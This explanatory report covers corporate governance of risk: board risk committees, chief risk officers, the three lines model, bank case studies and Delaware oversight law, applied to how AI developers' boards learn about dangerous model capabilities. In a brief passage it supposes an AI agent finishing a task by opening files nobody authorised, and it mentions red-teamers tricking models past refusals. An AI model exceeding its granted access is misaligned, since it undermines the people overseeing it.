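# Board risk committees, chief risk officers and the oversight of AI model risk

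## What are board risk committees, chief risk officers and AI model risk?

A board risk committee is a group of directors appointed by a company's full board to oversee the company's risks. A chief risk officer (CRO) is the executive who measures the risks that other executives take and objects when those risks look too large. Both have much of their present standing because bank regulators gave them far more attention after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Companies that train and release the most capable general AI models ("AI developers") face a related problem, because their directors are accountable for dangers that only specialists can measure, and those specialists work for the managers whom the directors are supposed to supervise.

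### The board and its committees

A company's board of directors has authority over its chief executive. *Corporate governance* (2026), a set of principles from the Basel Committee, an international committee of bank supervisors, defines the board as the body that supervises management. The board chooses the chief executive, approves the company's strategy and annual accounts, and decides how much risk the company may take in pursuit of its goals, which bankers call its risk appetite. Directors leave running the company, including making loans and training AI models, to its managers and staff. They question the people who do this work and can dismiss the most senior executives.

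Some countries let managers sit on the board, and some let the chief executive chair it, while others keep supervisors and managers in separate bodies. A board full of managers would be supervising itself, so most governance codes call for some independent directors, who have no job at the company and no tie to it that would bias their judgement. The Basel Committee's definition also excludes directors under pressure from owners or politicians, so a director who takes instructions from a bank's largest shareholder would not qualify, even if he or she had never worked at the bank.

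A full board oversees the whole company, from executive pay to lawsuits, and cannot examine any of it in depth. It therefore sets up committees of a few directors each, which work under written charters and report back to the board. The whole board remains responsible for the work it delegates, including any danger a risk committee misses.

Many people confuse the risk committee with the older and better-known audit committee. An audit committee oversees the company's financial reporting and its auditors, both external and internal. Much of its work concerns whether the company's records are accurate and its controls work. A risk committee advises the board on the risks the company is running now and might run in future, watches whether managers stay within the limits the board has approved, and oversees the CRO. At a bank, the audit committee would ask whether managers had recorded last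 year's loan losses correctly, while the risk committee would ask how much the bank could lose if property prices fell by a third next year. Their work overlaps, as when a control fails, and the Basel Committee asks the two committees to exchange information, but it wants them to be separate and have different chairs.

### The chief risk officer and the three lines

Directors on a risk committee need someone inside the company who works full time on risk and has no stake in what the assessments find. At a bank this is the chief risk officer (CRO), who runs a department that identifies and measures risks, turns the board's risk appetite into numerical limits and reports when a business unit breaches one. The CRO is not responsible for revenue, because an executive who earned a bonus on loans would be a poor judge of them. The CRO should also have direct access to the board or its risk committee,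 meaning the right to report to and meet with it without going through the chief executive. Some of those meetings may be executive sessions, which managers attend only if the directors invite them.

There is less agreement on how closely a CRO should be involved in business decisions. A CRO who sits on the committee that approves large loans learns a lot about them, but may later have to criticise a loan he or she voted for. Some banks therefore let the CRO veto a loan but never approve one.

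The CRO's department is part of a wider division of labour called the three lines model (formerly, and still often, "three lines of defence"). First-line staff take and manage risks. Second-line staff monitor those risks and challenge the people who take them. Third-line staff, the internal auditors, check the work of both and report to the board rather than to the managers they inspect.

Suppose, for example, that a bank has lent $10 billion against office buildings and its board has approved a limit of $12 billion on such loans.

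The lending department is the first line. Its staff find the borrowers, check how much rent each building brings in, agree the terms and chase late payments. They "own" the risk, meaning they are the first people responsible for preventing bad loans. They are also supposed to report honestly on the loans they have made, but they have an incentive not to if their pay rises with the amount they lend.

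The risk department, under the CRO, belongs to the second line, together with the compliance staff who look out for breaches of the law. Nobody in the risk department makes loans. Its staff add up the office loans across the whole bank, compare the total with the $12 billion limit and estimate the likely losses. Say that their statistical model predicts that borrowers who owe 2% of the money will default within a year, and that the bank will fail to recover 40% of what those borrowers owe. The expected loss is then

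$10 billion × 0.02 × 0.40 = $80 million.

Now tenants begin to leave the buildings, and the risk staff conclude that a default rate of 6% is more realistic. The expected loss triples to $240 million, but the bank is still well within its limit. The CRO takes the new figure to the head of lending and asks for fewer loans or stricter terms. If the head of lending refuses, the CRO can take the dispute to the risk committee.

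Some months later, internal auditors review whether the lenders and the risk staff did what they were supposed to do. They pull a sample of loan files and check whether the rents in the files match the leases, whether the lenders reported late payments on time, and whether the risk staff compared the total with the limit. They do not lend or build their own loss model. They report their findings to the audit committee.

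Nobody is sure where the three lines of defence model came from. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) traces it to the late 1990s or early 2000s, with theories of military, sporting and quality-control origins, and says it became much more popular after the financial crisis. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it, but he could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk.

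The three lines model is still changing. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's main body, replaced its earlier paper on the model in July 2026, and the IIA's *Statements of Position* now treat the board as the model's main audience. The revision kept the basic structure, according to Mims (2026) in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, a summary for an accounting firm. There is disagreement about how much power the second line should have. A critic in GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* rejects the idea that risk staff set policy. The critic argues that they may recommend a policy, but management and often the board have to approve it, and that the real purpose of a risk department is to help other people make decisions.

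Whichever view is right, the risk staff depend on the lenders for facts. If the lending department leaves the departing tenants out of its files, the risk department's model will keep producing $80 million, and the report to the risk committee will look reassuring. Schuett lists this among the standard criticisms of the three lines of defence model, since people in the second line may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Internal auditors might catch the omission, but they check only samples and do so afterwards.

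### Two meanings of "model risk"

The $80 million estimate is also an example of what bankers call "model risk". The risk staff's statistical model was wrong, perhaps because its builders had used data from years when the offices were full. A bank that trusted it would have lent too much and set aside too little for losses.

The Federal Reserve and two other American banking agencies jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) on 17 April. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, and model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from using one. Losses can arise even when the model has no errors, for example if a bank applies a good model of home loans to loans on office blocks.

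The main remedy is validation, in which specialists check whether the model's design makes sense and compare its predictions with what later happened. Validation normally begins before the bank first relies on the model. The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective about them, and enough standing in the company to get changes made.

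AI model risk is the risk of serious harm from what an AI model can do or tends to do. Some of the danger comes from a model's abilities combined with a user's intentions. For example, if a developer releases a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, a criminal group could use it to break into a hospital's computers. A model can also cause harm when no user intends any. For example, a company might give a model broad access to its systems and a task to complete, and the model might complete it by opening files that nobody authorised it to open.

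The difference affects what a board has to look for. A more accurate credit model is generally safer to use, but an AI model that gets better at programming or biology can become more dangerous, so directors cannot treat good performance as evidence of lower risk. The losses also fall on different people. A faulty credit model costs the bank money first, which gives its shareholders a reason to care, whereas most of the damage from a cyberattack using an AI model would fall on people with no connection to the developer.

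The Federal Reserve and the other agencies left generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) out of their 2026 guidance on banks' models, saying that both are new and changing quickly. They told banks to rely on their general risk management for such systems. An AI developer can therefore borrow mostly the organisation around the models from banking: the committee, the CRO, the three lines and the habit of expert challenge. Banks use these to deal with loans, trades and faulty statistics, but in the rest of this report "AI model risk" always means harm from the AI model itself.

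### What an AI developer tests

AI developers find out about these dangers mainly through technical evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards work. Testers might give a model a series of hacking tasks in a closed network and record how many it completes. They might check whether it still follows its instructions when a shortcut is available. To test the safeguards, they might spend days trying to trick the model into answering requests it is supposed to refuse.

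Such tests find only the dangers that someone thought to test for. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore also recommend open-ended red-teaming, in which testers from inside and outside the company probe a model for dangers nobody has listed. They give the example of models that can take in very long documents. A developer might carefully check what such a model learned about biology during training but overlook what it could learn from papers a user supplies later.

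A board can learn little from a model's test score until someone has decided what score would be alarming. Developers do this by setting a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. Campos and colleagues describe one way to set it. The developer first states how much risk it will tolerate, for example no more than a 10% chance per year that its model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then asks experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise that risk by a given amount, and uses those tasks as the threshold. Under the resulting "if-then" rule, if the model can complete the tasks, then the safeguards must meet a standard the developer set beforehand, such as blocking a certain share of malicious requests.

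Fixing any two of the tolerable risk, the threshold and the standard for safeguards determines the third. Campos and colleagues point out that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice a developer can mainly adjust how capable a model it builds or releases. Limiting capability puts a company that competes on it at a disadvantage.

It also matters who sets the risk tolerance. In aviation, a government regulator does. America's Federal Aviation Administration requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found in early 2025 that no AI developer had stated its risk tolerance in comparable terms, and that no regulator had done so for them. Several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published safety frameworks, but developers can change thresholds they set for themselves.

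The people who run the tests normally see the results first. They are mostly the developer's own research and safety staff, sometimes joined by outside testers to whom the developer has given access. Their managers see the results next, followed by the executives who decide whether to release the model. Directors see the results last, usually as a summary.

### Part-time directors and full-time managers

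An independent director does not work at the company, and so spends most of the working week elsewhere. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) stressed that directors must give the role enough time, but even a diligent director will never know a loan book as well as the lenders do, or an AI model as well as the people who trained it. Independence makes close knowledge harder to gain, because the surest way to learn what is happening inside a company is to work there, which would end the director's independence.

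Directors rely on managers to inform them. The Basel Committee expects senior managers to give the board the information it needs to supervise them and judge their performance, which in effect asks managers to supply the evidence for their own assessment. It also asks for short reports that put the important things first, because a board cannot read everything. This is sensible advice, but the person who decides what is important generally reports to the chief executive.

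A misleading report at a bank eventually comes to light, because borrowers stop paying and the losses appear in accounts that outside auditors check. An AI model's ability to help an attacker doesn't appear in any accounts. Until someone uses that ability, the only evidence of it may be test results that the developer's own staff produced and its executives passed on. A director who doubts what the executives report has to ask someone else, and nearly everyone who could give an informed answer works for the chief executive.

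## Why can management's control of information defeat a board?

A chief executive may have a sensible reason to tell the directors less, and the reason gets stronger as the directors become more independent. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007, models this idea mathematically. It starts from the fact that directors use the same information to advise the chief executive and to monitor them. The chief executive welcomes good advice, but monitoring, in the model, means that the directors overrule a decision that would hurt shareholders.

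### The friendly-boards model

The company in the model has to choose one project, which Adams and Ferreira represent as a number. It could be the amount to invest in a new business. The best number for shareholders lies somewhere between 0 and 1, but nobody knows it at the start. The chief executive wants a number that differs from the best one by a fixed bias, *g*, and also gets a private benefit, *b*, from being the person who decides. That benefit might be pride, or authority over subordinates who would respect an overruled boss less. Events then run in this order:

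1. Shareholders elect a board whose independence, *I*, is between 0 and 1. Independent directors find it less costly to overrule the chief executive, because their careers don't depend on that person.
2. The chief executive learns which group of projects is worth investigating and decides whether to tell the board. Sometimes the directors find out anyway.
3. The directors investigate one group of projects, which is all they have time for. If they know which group matters, they discover the best project. Otherwise they learn nothing useful. They also decide how hard to monitor.
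4. If the monitoring succeeds, the board imposes its choice. If it fails, the directors give their advice and the chief executive decides.

A board that knows the best project has more to gain from taking over, so it monitors harder. By sharing information, the chief executive therefore raises the chance of being overruled. The increase is *I* × *V*, where *V* is the uncertainty (the variance) about the best project that remains after the chief executive has heard an informed board's advice. Some uncertainty always remains, because the directors know that the chief executive is biased and keep their advice vague. Without any useful advice the variance would be 1/12, so the chief executive shares the information only if

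1/12 − *V* ≥ *I* × *V* × (*b* − *V*).

The left side is the value of better advice. The right side is the extra chance of being overruled, multiplied by what it costs the chief executive to lose control. (The cost is slightly less than *b* because an informed board that takes over at least chooses well.)

Suppose that *g* is 0.05 and *b* is 8. An informed board would then tell the chief executive which of three ranges the best project falls in. This advice reduces the variance from 0.083 to 0.016, so it is worth 0.067. If the board is fully independent, sharing information raises the chance of being overruled by 1.6 percentage points. The expected loss is 0.127, which is more than the advice is worth, so the chief executive withholds the information. If the board's independence is only 0.5, the expected loss falls to 0.064 and the chief executive shares it. The chief executive shares information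 only when the board's independence is below about 0.53.

In this example, shareholders do much better with the friendlier, half-independent board. Their expected loss is 0.018 if that board hears the information, compared with 0.086 if the board is fully independent and has no other way to get it. Nobody has measured *g* or *b* at a real company, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

Shareholders don't always want a friendly board. If the chief executive cares little about control, shareholders can have a board that is both fully independent and fully informed. If the chief executive cares about control enormously, shareholders may elect a fully independent board and accept that it will know less because the chief executive won't share information with it. But Adams and Ferreira prove that shareholders never make this choice once the chief executive is sufficiently likely to be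 the only one with the information. This result is uncomfortable for companies whose directors cannot easily learn about the product by themselves, such as AI developers.

Adams and Ferreira's argument rests on several assumptions, the most important of which is that the board depends on the chief executive for its facts about the company. A chief risk officer with direct access to the board would reduce this dependence, provided that the officer knew what was going on. They also assume that the board cannot simply punish a chief executive for withholding information. Directors can dismiss a chief executive whom they catch doing so, and OpenAI's board gave a lack of candour as its reason for a dismissal in 2023, but part-time directors may not know what information to ask for.

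The model also concerns business strategy, on which a chief executive might want the directors' opinion. A chief executive who learns that a product is dangerous, however, may expect little useful advice from the board and a lot of interference. The left side of the formula then shrinks towards zero, and even a fairly friendly board hears nothing. So the model probably understates the problem for a risk committee.

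Adams and Ferreira suggest that separating a board's advisory and monitoring roles can help, as in countries where one board manages and another supervises. The chief executive can then speak freely to the advisers without giving the monitors information to use against them. They think an audit committee may partly separate the roles within a single board. But a risk committee mainly monitors, so separation gives the chief executive no new reason to confide in it.

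Adams and Ferreira's model is theoretical, and the evidence for it is limited. They say it would be difficult to test how much information managers share with their boards.

### How a true report can mislead

Managers in the model either share what they know or keep quiet, but real managers have many options in between, most of which require no false statement. Take the bank from the previous section, which has lent $10 billion against office buildings under a limit of $12 billion.

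- **Selection.** The lending department reports on the buildings it has inspected this quarter. It chose the ones that were easiest to visit, which are also the fullest.
- **Averaging.** Borrowers who owe 2% of the money are behind on their payments, which sounds manageable. But all of them are in one city, where the bank has lent $1 billion and a fifth of it is in trouble.
- **Lateness.** The risk department's warning is on page 240 of a set of papers that directors receive the evening before the meeting. Or it arrives the following quarter, after the bank has renewed the loans.
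- **Colour ratings.** Many boards get a page of red, amber and green boxes. Office lending is green because it is under its limit, even though the expected loss has tripled.
- **Redefinition.** The bank decides that buildings with shops on the ground floor count as retail property. Office lending falls to $9 billion without anyone repaying a loan. Silicon Valley Bank did something similar in 2022 when it changed the assumptions behind its measure of interest-rate risk.

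Each of these can also happen innocently. Somebody has to shorten the papers, and averages and colours are normal ways to do it, so they are hard for a director to object to, especially one who does not know the subject. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* (2026), four advisers and academics describe boards that leave AI to the chief technology officer and get "a sanitized two-page update once a quarter". They don't say how many such boards they have seen, but they cite a 2025 survey by the accounting firm EY in which two-thirds of directors said their boards knew too little about AI.

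### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In 2012 its London traders lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One trader's positions were so large that other traders called him the London Whale.

JPMorgan limited this trading partly through value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. According to a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the office then adopted a new model that halved VaR from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, although the traders had not reduced their risk, and they went on to add to their positions.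 In April the bank published a first-quarter average VaR of $67 million without mentioning the new model. In May it returned to the old model and gave $129 million for the same quarter.

The traders were also valuing their positions too generously. A separate group was supposed to check those valuations, but according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that group failed to pass important information to senior managers during the first quarter, so at first the senior managers themselves were missing some of the facts.

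That changed in the spring, as they began deciding how to repair the controls and how much to disclose. They knew by then that the controls had broken down badly, but the board's audit committee was still "in the dark about the extent of these problems", according to an SEC statement. The committee needed this information to judge whether the bank's published figures were right. JPMorgan admitted the facts and paid the SEC a $200 million penalty. The admission makes this unusually good evidence, because companies often settle such cases without admitting anything.

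The JPMorgan case also shows a gap in the friendly-boards model, in which a single chief executive holds all the information. Information can pass through several layers of a company and stop at any of them. At JPMorgan, the traders had something to hide from the people who checked them, the checkers didn't tell senior managers enough, and senior managers then failed to tell the directors.

### Wells Fargo's sales practices

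Employees in Wells Fargo's retail bank opened accounts for customers without their permission to meet high sales targets. Some people inside the bank had long known about bad sales practices. In 2004 an internal investigation found that sales misrepresentation was increasing, according to the House Committee on Financial Services' *Republican Staff Report*. The committee's staff blamed a culture of "strong deference" to the heads of business lines, who were told to run their businesses as if they owned them.

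The board heard much less. In 2014 it began to receive reports that listed sales practices as a risk. In May 2015 managers told the board's risk committee that the retail bank had dismissed 230 people, and the directors took this to be the total. The real number was about 5,300 over five years. The board says it learned this only in September 2016, when regulators and a city official announced a penalty, as Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* recounts.

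Four directors and an outside law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents for Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). They put much of the blame on Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the retail bank. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*, they concluded that she disliked hearing negative information, tried to stop colleagues from escalating investigations, and withheld the number of dismissals from the board.

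The obvious problem with this account is that the directors were investigating a failure in which they had taken part. The chairman, who led the investigation, had sat on the board since 2003 (Financial Advisor, *Best Banker in America Blamed for Wells Fargo Sales Scandal*). Bloxham (2017) wrote in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the directors had failed to get at the root causes, and faulted them for passing over their own role. An adviser to institutional investors recommended voting against 12 of the 15 directors.

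The critics have a point, because the *Los Angeles Times* had reported on the sales pressure in December 2013, and a director could have read the story and asked how many people the bank had dismissed. Tolstedt's secrecy and the board's lack of curiosity probably both contributed. But directors who say "nobody told us" are also defending themselves, which is a reason to read any board's explanation of a scandal with some caution.

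### Boeing's 737 MAX

Of these cases, Boeing is the most like an AI developer, because the danger lay partly in software and specialists had learned about it through tests. The 737 MAX had an automatic system, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Investigators for a US House committee found that, in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after MCAS acted on false sensor readings.

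Boeing's shareholders sued the directors, using internal company records to describe what information the board had received. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that safety was not a regular item at meetings, and that managers' updates dealt mainly with production and cost. Staff had no established way to bring safety complaints to the directors. After the first crash, the chief executive assured the board that the aircraft was safe and held an optional call for directors in late November. The directors put off their own investigation, and the second crash came a few months later.

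One side in a lawsuit alleged that Boeing's board had never asked for safety figures, so managers did not need to manipulate any in the board's papers. By that account, an independent director could have read every page the company sent and still not known about MCAS. No court tested the allegations at trial.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what directors must do to stay informed. The leading case is *Caremark* (1996). Shareholders can win a claim under it (a "Caremark claim") by showing either that the directors made no real effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, or that the directors had such a system and consciously ignored it, usually by disregarding a clear warning (a "red flag").

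In both cases the shareholders have to prove bad faith. Carelessness is not enough, and most companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for it. Mondaq (2021) reports that a Delaware judge has called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" on which to win.

The claims became somewhat easier to bring after *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because the board had no committee or regular process for food safety. Managers had given the directors some favourable information about safety and left out worrying test results. The court treated food safety as "mission critical" for a company that made food, and other judges have since applied the principle to drug trials and financial reporting, according to Sidley's *Delaware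 Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*.

The Boeing ruling of September 2021 extended this to aircraft. The judge refused to dismiss the case, holding that the shareholders had adequately alleged both that the board had no system for reporting on safety and that it ignored a red flag, the first crash. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place the ruling in a series of cases that followed product-safety disasters. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which JD Supra calls "staggering". Insurers paid the money to Boeing, and none went to the victims' families, because shareholders bring such claims on the company's behalf.

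In January 2023 a Delaware judge held that executives have a similar duty. The case concerned McDonald's former head of human resources, whom shareholders accused of ignoring sexual harassment. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their area and report serious warnings upwards. A chief risk officer's area would presumably cover most of the company. An executive who hides a danger from the board may therefore be breaching a legal duty as well as company policy.

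Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and outside experts, if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's competence. A board of part-time directors could not function without relying on such reports.

### Does the law reward knowing less?

Some lawyers read these cases as a strong reason to ask for more. Weil Gotshal (2021) took the Boeing decision as a reminder that boards should monitor the most important product-safety risks and keep records that prove it. Shareholders who suspect a failure can demand certain company records before they sue, and if the minutes contain no discussion of safety, a judge may infer that none took place. (Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which makes those documents matter even more.)

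The Boeing directors' ignorance did not protect them at this stage. Kramer Levin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Caremark Claim to Proceed Against Boeing Directors* reports the judge's view that the alleged facts directly met the requirement of scienter, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. A board that has never asked about its company's main danger can therefore be in more legal trouble than one that asked and got a bad answer. The McDonald's case supports this reading. The directors there had received warnings about harassment and had done something in response, and the judge dismissed the claims against them in March 2023.

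The opposite view starts from the second kind of Caremark claim, since a director cannot consciously ignore a warning that never arrived. Every extra report a board requests may contain a red flag, which the directors then have to act on or risk a lawsuit. Suppose a risk committee gets a green safety rating each quarter, discusses it for ten minutes and records the discussion. It has a reporting system, and it can say it relied on its officers in good faith. If the committee asked for the raw test results, it might find something alarming, and its members might disagree about what to do. A director who cared only about avoiding liability might therefore prefer to see just the green rating.

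Both views are partly right, because they concern different decisions. The law gives directors a good reason to set up a reporting system and respond to its warnings, but much less reason to find out whether the system works. The four writers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog apply Caremark to AI and argue that a board which never seriously discusses the subject may fail the duty to have a reporting system. They are probably right where AI is central to the business, but a board could fix that failure with the kind of two-page quarterly update they criticise.

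Wells Fargo's risk committee had a reporting system in May 2015, and it reported 230 dismissals. The directors would have needed another source, or at least a more pointed question, to discover the other 5,000 or so. Delaware's courts largely let directors decide how to design the reporting system, so Caremark does not require a board to have a risk officer who reports directly to it.

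## Do independent chairs and direct access for risk officers make banks safer?

American bank regulators go further than Delaware's courts and require a chief risk officer (CRO) who reports directly to directors, at least at the largest banks. The evidence that this makes banks safer is mixed. Banks that gave their CROs high standing fared better in the financial crisis than other banks. But banks that set up a risk committee or appointed a CRO because the law required it did not become measurably less risky.

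### What the rules require

The Federal Reserve's main rule, 12 CFR 252.33, applies to bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with average assets of at least $100 billion. As of 10 July 2026, *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, showed that the Federal Reserve had last amended the section in 2019. Each company must have a risk committee with a written charter and no other duties. The committee approves the company's risk-management policies and reports directly to the full board. It must meet and review a report from the chief risk officer at least once a quarter, and keep full records.

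The committee's membership requirements are modest. One member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial company. The chair cannot have worked for the company in the past three years or be an immediate relative of anyone who was an executive officer there in that time. The chair must also pass the usual test of independence for directors of listed companies. The rule describes the whole committee as independent, but these independence tests apply only to the chair.

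The CRO oversees the company's risk limits and must tell the committee about new risks and about failures in risk management. The CRO reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive. The company must pay the CRO in a way that is consistent with an objective assessment of risk. The rule does not specify who hires or dismisses the CRO.

Under the Basel Committee's 2015 principles, the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of a CRO and any other change to the position. The CRO should also have enough stature, resources and access to the board. The principles are guidelines for supervisors worldwide and bind a bank only where its country has adopted them.

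National banks in the United States also have the "heightened standards" guidelines of their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). According to OCC (2025), these began in 2010 as a programme of closer supervision and became formal guidelines in 2014. They set standards for each of the three lines. Under the guidelines, directors should also actively oversee management, exercise independent judgement and assess their own performance.

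The OCC may soon apply these standards to far fewer banks. In December 2025 it proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets, although it could still include a smaller bank it considered highly complex or unusually risky. The change would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). It was still a proposal when KPMG wrote in January 2026.

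The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, also required a risk committee at every listed bank with at least $10 billion of assets and a CRO at those with at least $50 billion. A 2018 law raised the committee threshold to $50 billion, according to *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, a 2023 article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A separate Federal Reserve rule now covers committees at companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets.

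### What an independent chair controls

A committee chair normally has one vote, like every other member. The chair's influence comes from deciding what the committee discusses, what it reads and who attends its meetings.

A risk committee that meets four times a year for three hours has twelve hours a year to consider everything that could go wrong at a company with $100 billion of assets. A chair who puts an awkward subject first and gives it an hour will get a different discussion from one who leaves it to the last few minutes.

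The chair can also reject a page of colour ratings and ask for different papers, such as a list of every limit that a business unit has breached this quarter and when. The chair can insist on getting these papers a week early. Managers find it hard to refuse such requests, but they rarely volunteer the information unasked.

Executive sessions with the CRO work best if the chair holds one at every meeting. If the committee sees the CRO alone only when something is wrong, the chief executive will know that the CRO has complained. A routine ten-minute session protects a CRO who raises a concern, because the chief executive can't infer a complaint from the fact that the session took place.

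A chair who recently ran part of the bank would use all these powers over his or her own decisions. The three-year rule reduces this problem, but loans can last much longer than that, so a director who ran the lending department four years ago could pass the test while many of the loans he or she approved were still on the books. The test covers jobs, money and family, but not friendship or whether the chair dislikes arguments.

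The main studies of risk committees don't isolate the effect of an independent chair, so the case for having one rests mostly on this kind of reasoning, which seems sound to me as far as it goes.

### Why direct access depends on who controls the job

A CRO who is free to call the committee chair at any time may still not do so if the chief executive can dismiss the CRO at will. Suppose, using invented numbers, that dismissal would cost the CRO $4 million in lost pay and that going to the chair raises the chance of dismissal by 25 percentage points. Each call then has an expected cost of $1 million. If dismissal needed the committee's approval, the chance might rise by only 2 points, and the expected cost would fall to $80,000.

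Besides protecting the CRO from dismissal, the board needs to control the CRO's pay and appointment. A chief executive who cannot dismiss a CRO may still be able to cut the CRO's bonus, or may have hired someone unlikely to object. The Federal Reserve's rule covers access and, more loosely, pay, while the Basel principles cover hiring and dismissal. A bank that follows both gives its CRO a fair amount of protection.

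A CRO needs the chief executive's backing as well as access to the board, because someone has to make the head of lending obey a limit. Adams and Ferreira's argument about friendly boards probably also applies to the relationship between the CRO and lenders. If lenders think the CRO is spying for the directors, they have a reason to share less, and a fully independent CRO could have excellent access to the board but nothing useful to report. Reporting to both the committee and the chief executive is a compromise between keeping the CRO independent and securing management's cooperation.

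### One disputed limit at two banks

Consider again the bank with $10 billion of office loans and a limit of $12 billion. The head of lending wants to raise the limit to $15 billion, because rival banks are leaving the market and borrowers will pay more. He expects borrowers who owe 2% of the money to default. The CRO expects 6%. Both think the bank would fail to recover 40% of what those borrowers owe, so at the new limit their estimates of the loss are

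$15 billion × 0.02 × 0.40 = $120 million

$15 billion × 0.06 × 0.40 = $360 million.

At Bank A, the CRO reports only to the chief executive, who also sets the CRO's bonus. The chair of the risk committee used to run the bank. The chief executive listens to the lending and risk departments and asks them to agree on a figure before the board meets. They settle on 3%, which gives a loss of $180 million, and the paper for the committee presents this as their joint view. The directors discuss it for ten minutes and approve the new limit. Nobody has lied to them, but they never learn that the CRO expected a loss twice as large.

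At Bank B, the CRO reports to both the committee and the chief executive, and only the committee can approve the CRO's dismissal. The CRO's paper gives both estimates. The chair, who has never worked at the bank, puts the dispute first on the agenda and asks the head of lending what would have to happen to rents for the 2% estimate to be right. After the other executives leave, the CRO mentions that the lending department has been slow to hand over its files on departing tenants. The committee keeps the limit at $12 billion and asks internal audit to check a sample of the files before the next meeting.

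Bank B's arrangements bring the disagreement to the directors before someone else settles it, but the directors might still make the wrong decision. They could side with the head of lending, or side with the CRO and be wrong about the office market. If the extra $3 billion of loans would have earned a margin of 2%, refusing them costs the bank $60 million a year, and its shareholders will notice if Bank A is collecting that money.

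### Banks with strong risk officers did better in the crisis

The best-known evidence comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), which studied 72 listed American bank holding companies. Together they held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The study used each company's public filings from 1994 to 2009 to build an index of the strength of its risk management.

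Four of the six measures in the index record whether the company had a CRO, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two record whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance, and whether the committee met more often than the average one. Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six with principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives more weight to measures that tend to rise and fall together, so they did not have to choose the weights themselves.

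They were mainly interested in "tail risk", the danger of very large losses. For each year they took the 5% of trading days on which a company's shares did worst, about a dozen days, and averaged the losses. The typical average loss was 4.7%.

Companies with a higher index had lower tail risk the following year. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the gap between an average company and one that scores higher than five-sixths of its rivals, was associated with a 5.4% reduction in tail risk. This would lower a typical loss on a bad day from 4.7% to about 4.4%. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company only with itself in other years, the reduction was 13.2%, which would lower the loss to about 4.1%. Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008, and their tail risk was about 11%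 lower for each standard deviation.

These reductions are useful but not dramatic, and some of the results were fragile. Companies with stronger risk management at first seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis. The relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the very largest companies holding disproportionately more of them.

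It is also unclear which part of the index matters. In a separate test, Ellul and Yerramilli replaced the index with two measures, the CRO's relative pay and the quality of board oversight. Lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with better board oversight. But when they compared each company with itself over the whole period, neither measure was significantly related to tail risk. None of the six measures covers whom the CRO reported to or whether the committee's chair was independent, so the study is stronger evidence for giving risk officers high standing than for independent chairs or direct access.

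*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) is the most relevant study of direct access. It uses 2006 data on 372 banks, along with their share returns and return on equity from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, and banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the other risk management features examined made no significant difference.

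This is the closest thing to a direct test of the idea, and the result supports it. But it covers a single crisis, and share returns measure how much shareholders lost, which is not quite the same as how close a bank came to failing. Few of the banks had any senior risk officer, and only 49 of the 372 had a CRO on the executive board. The comparison also does not settle the merits of the Federal Reserve's rule, under which a CRO reports to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive.

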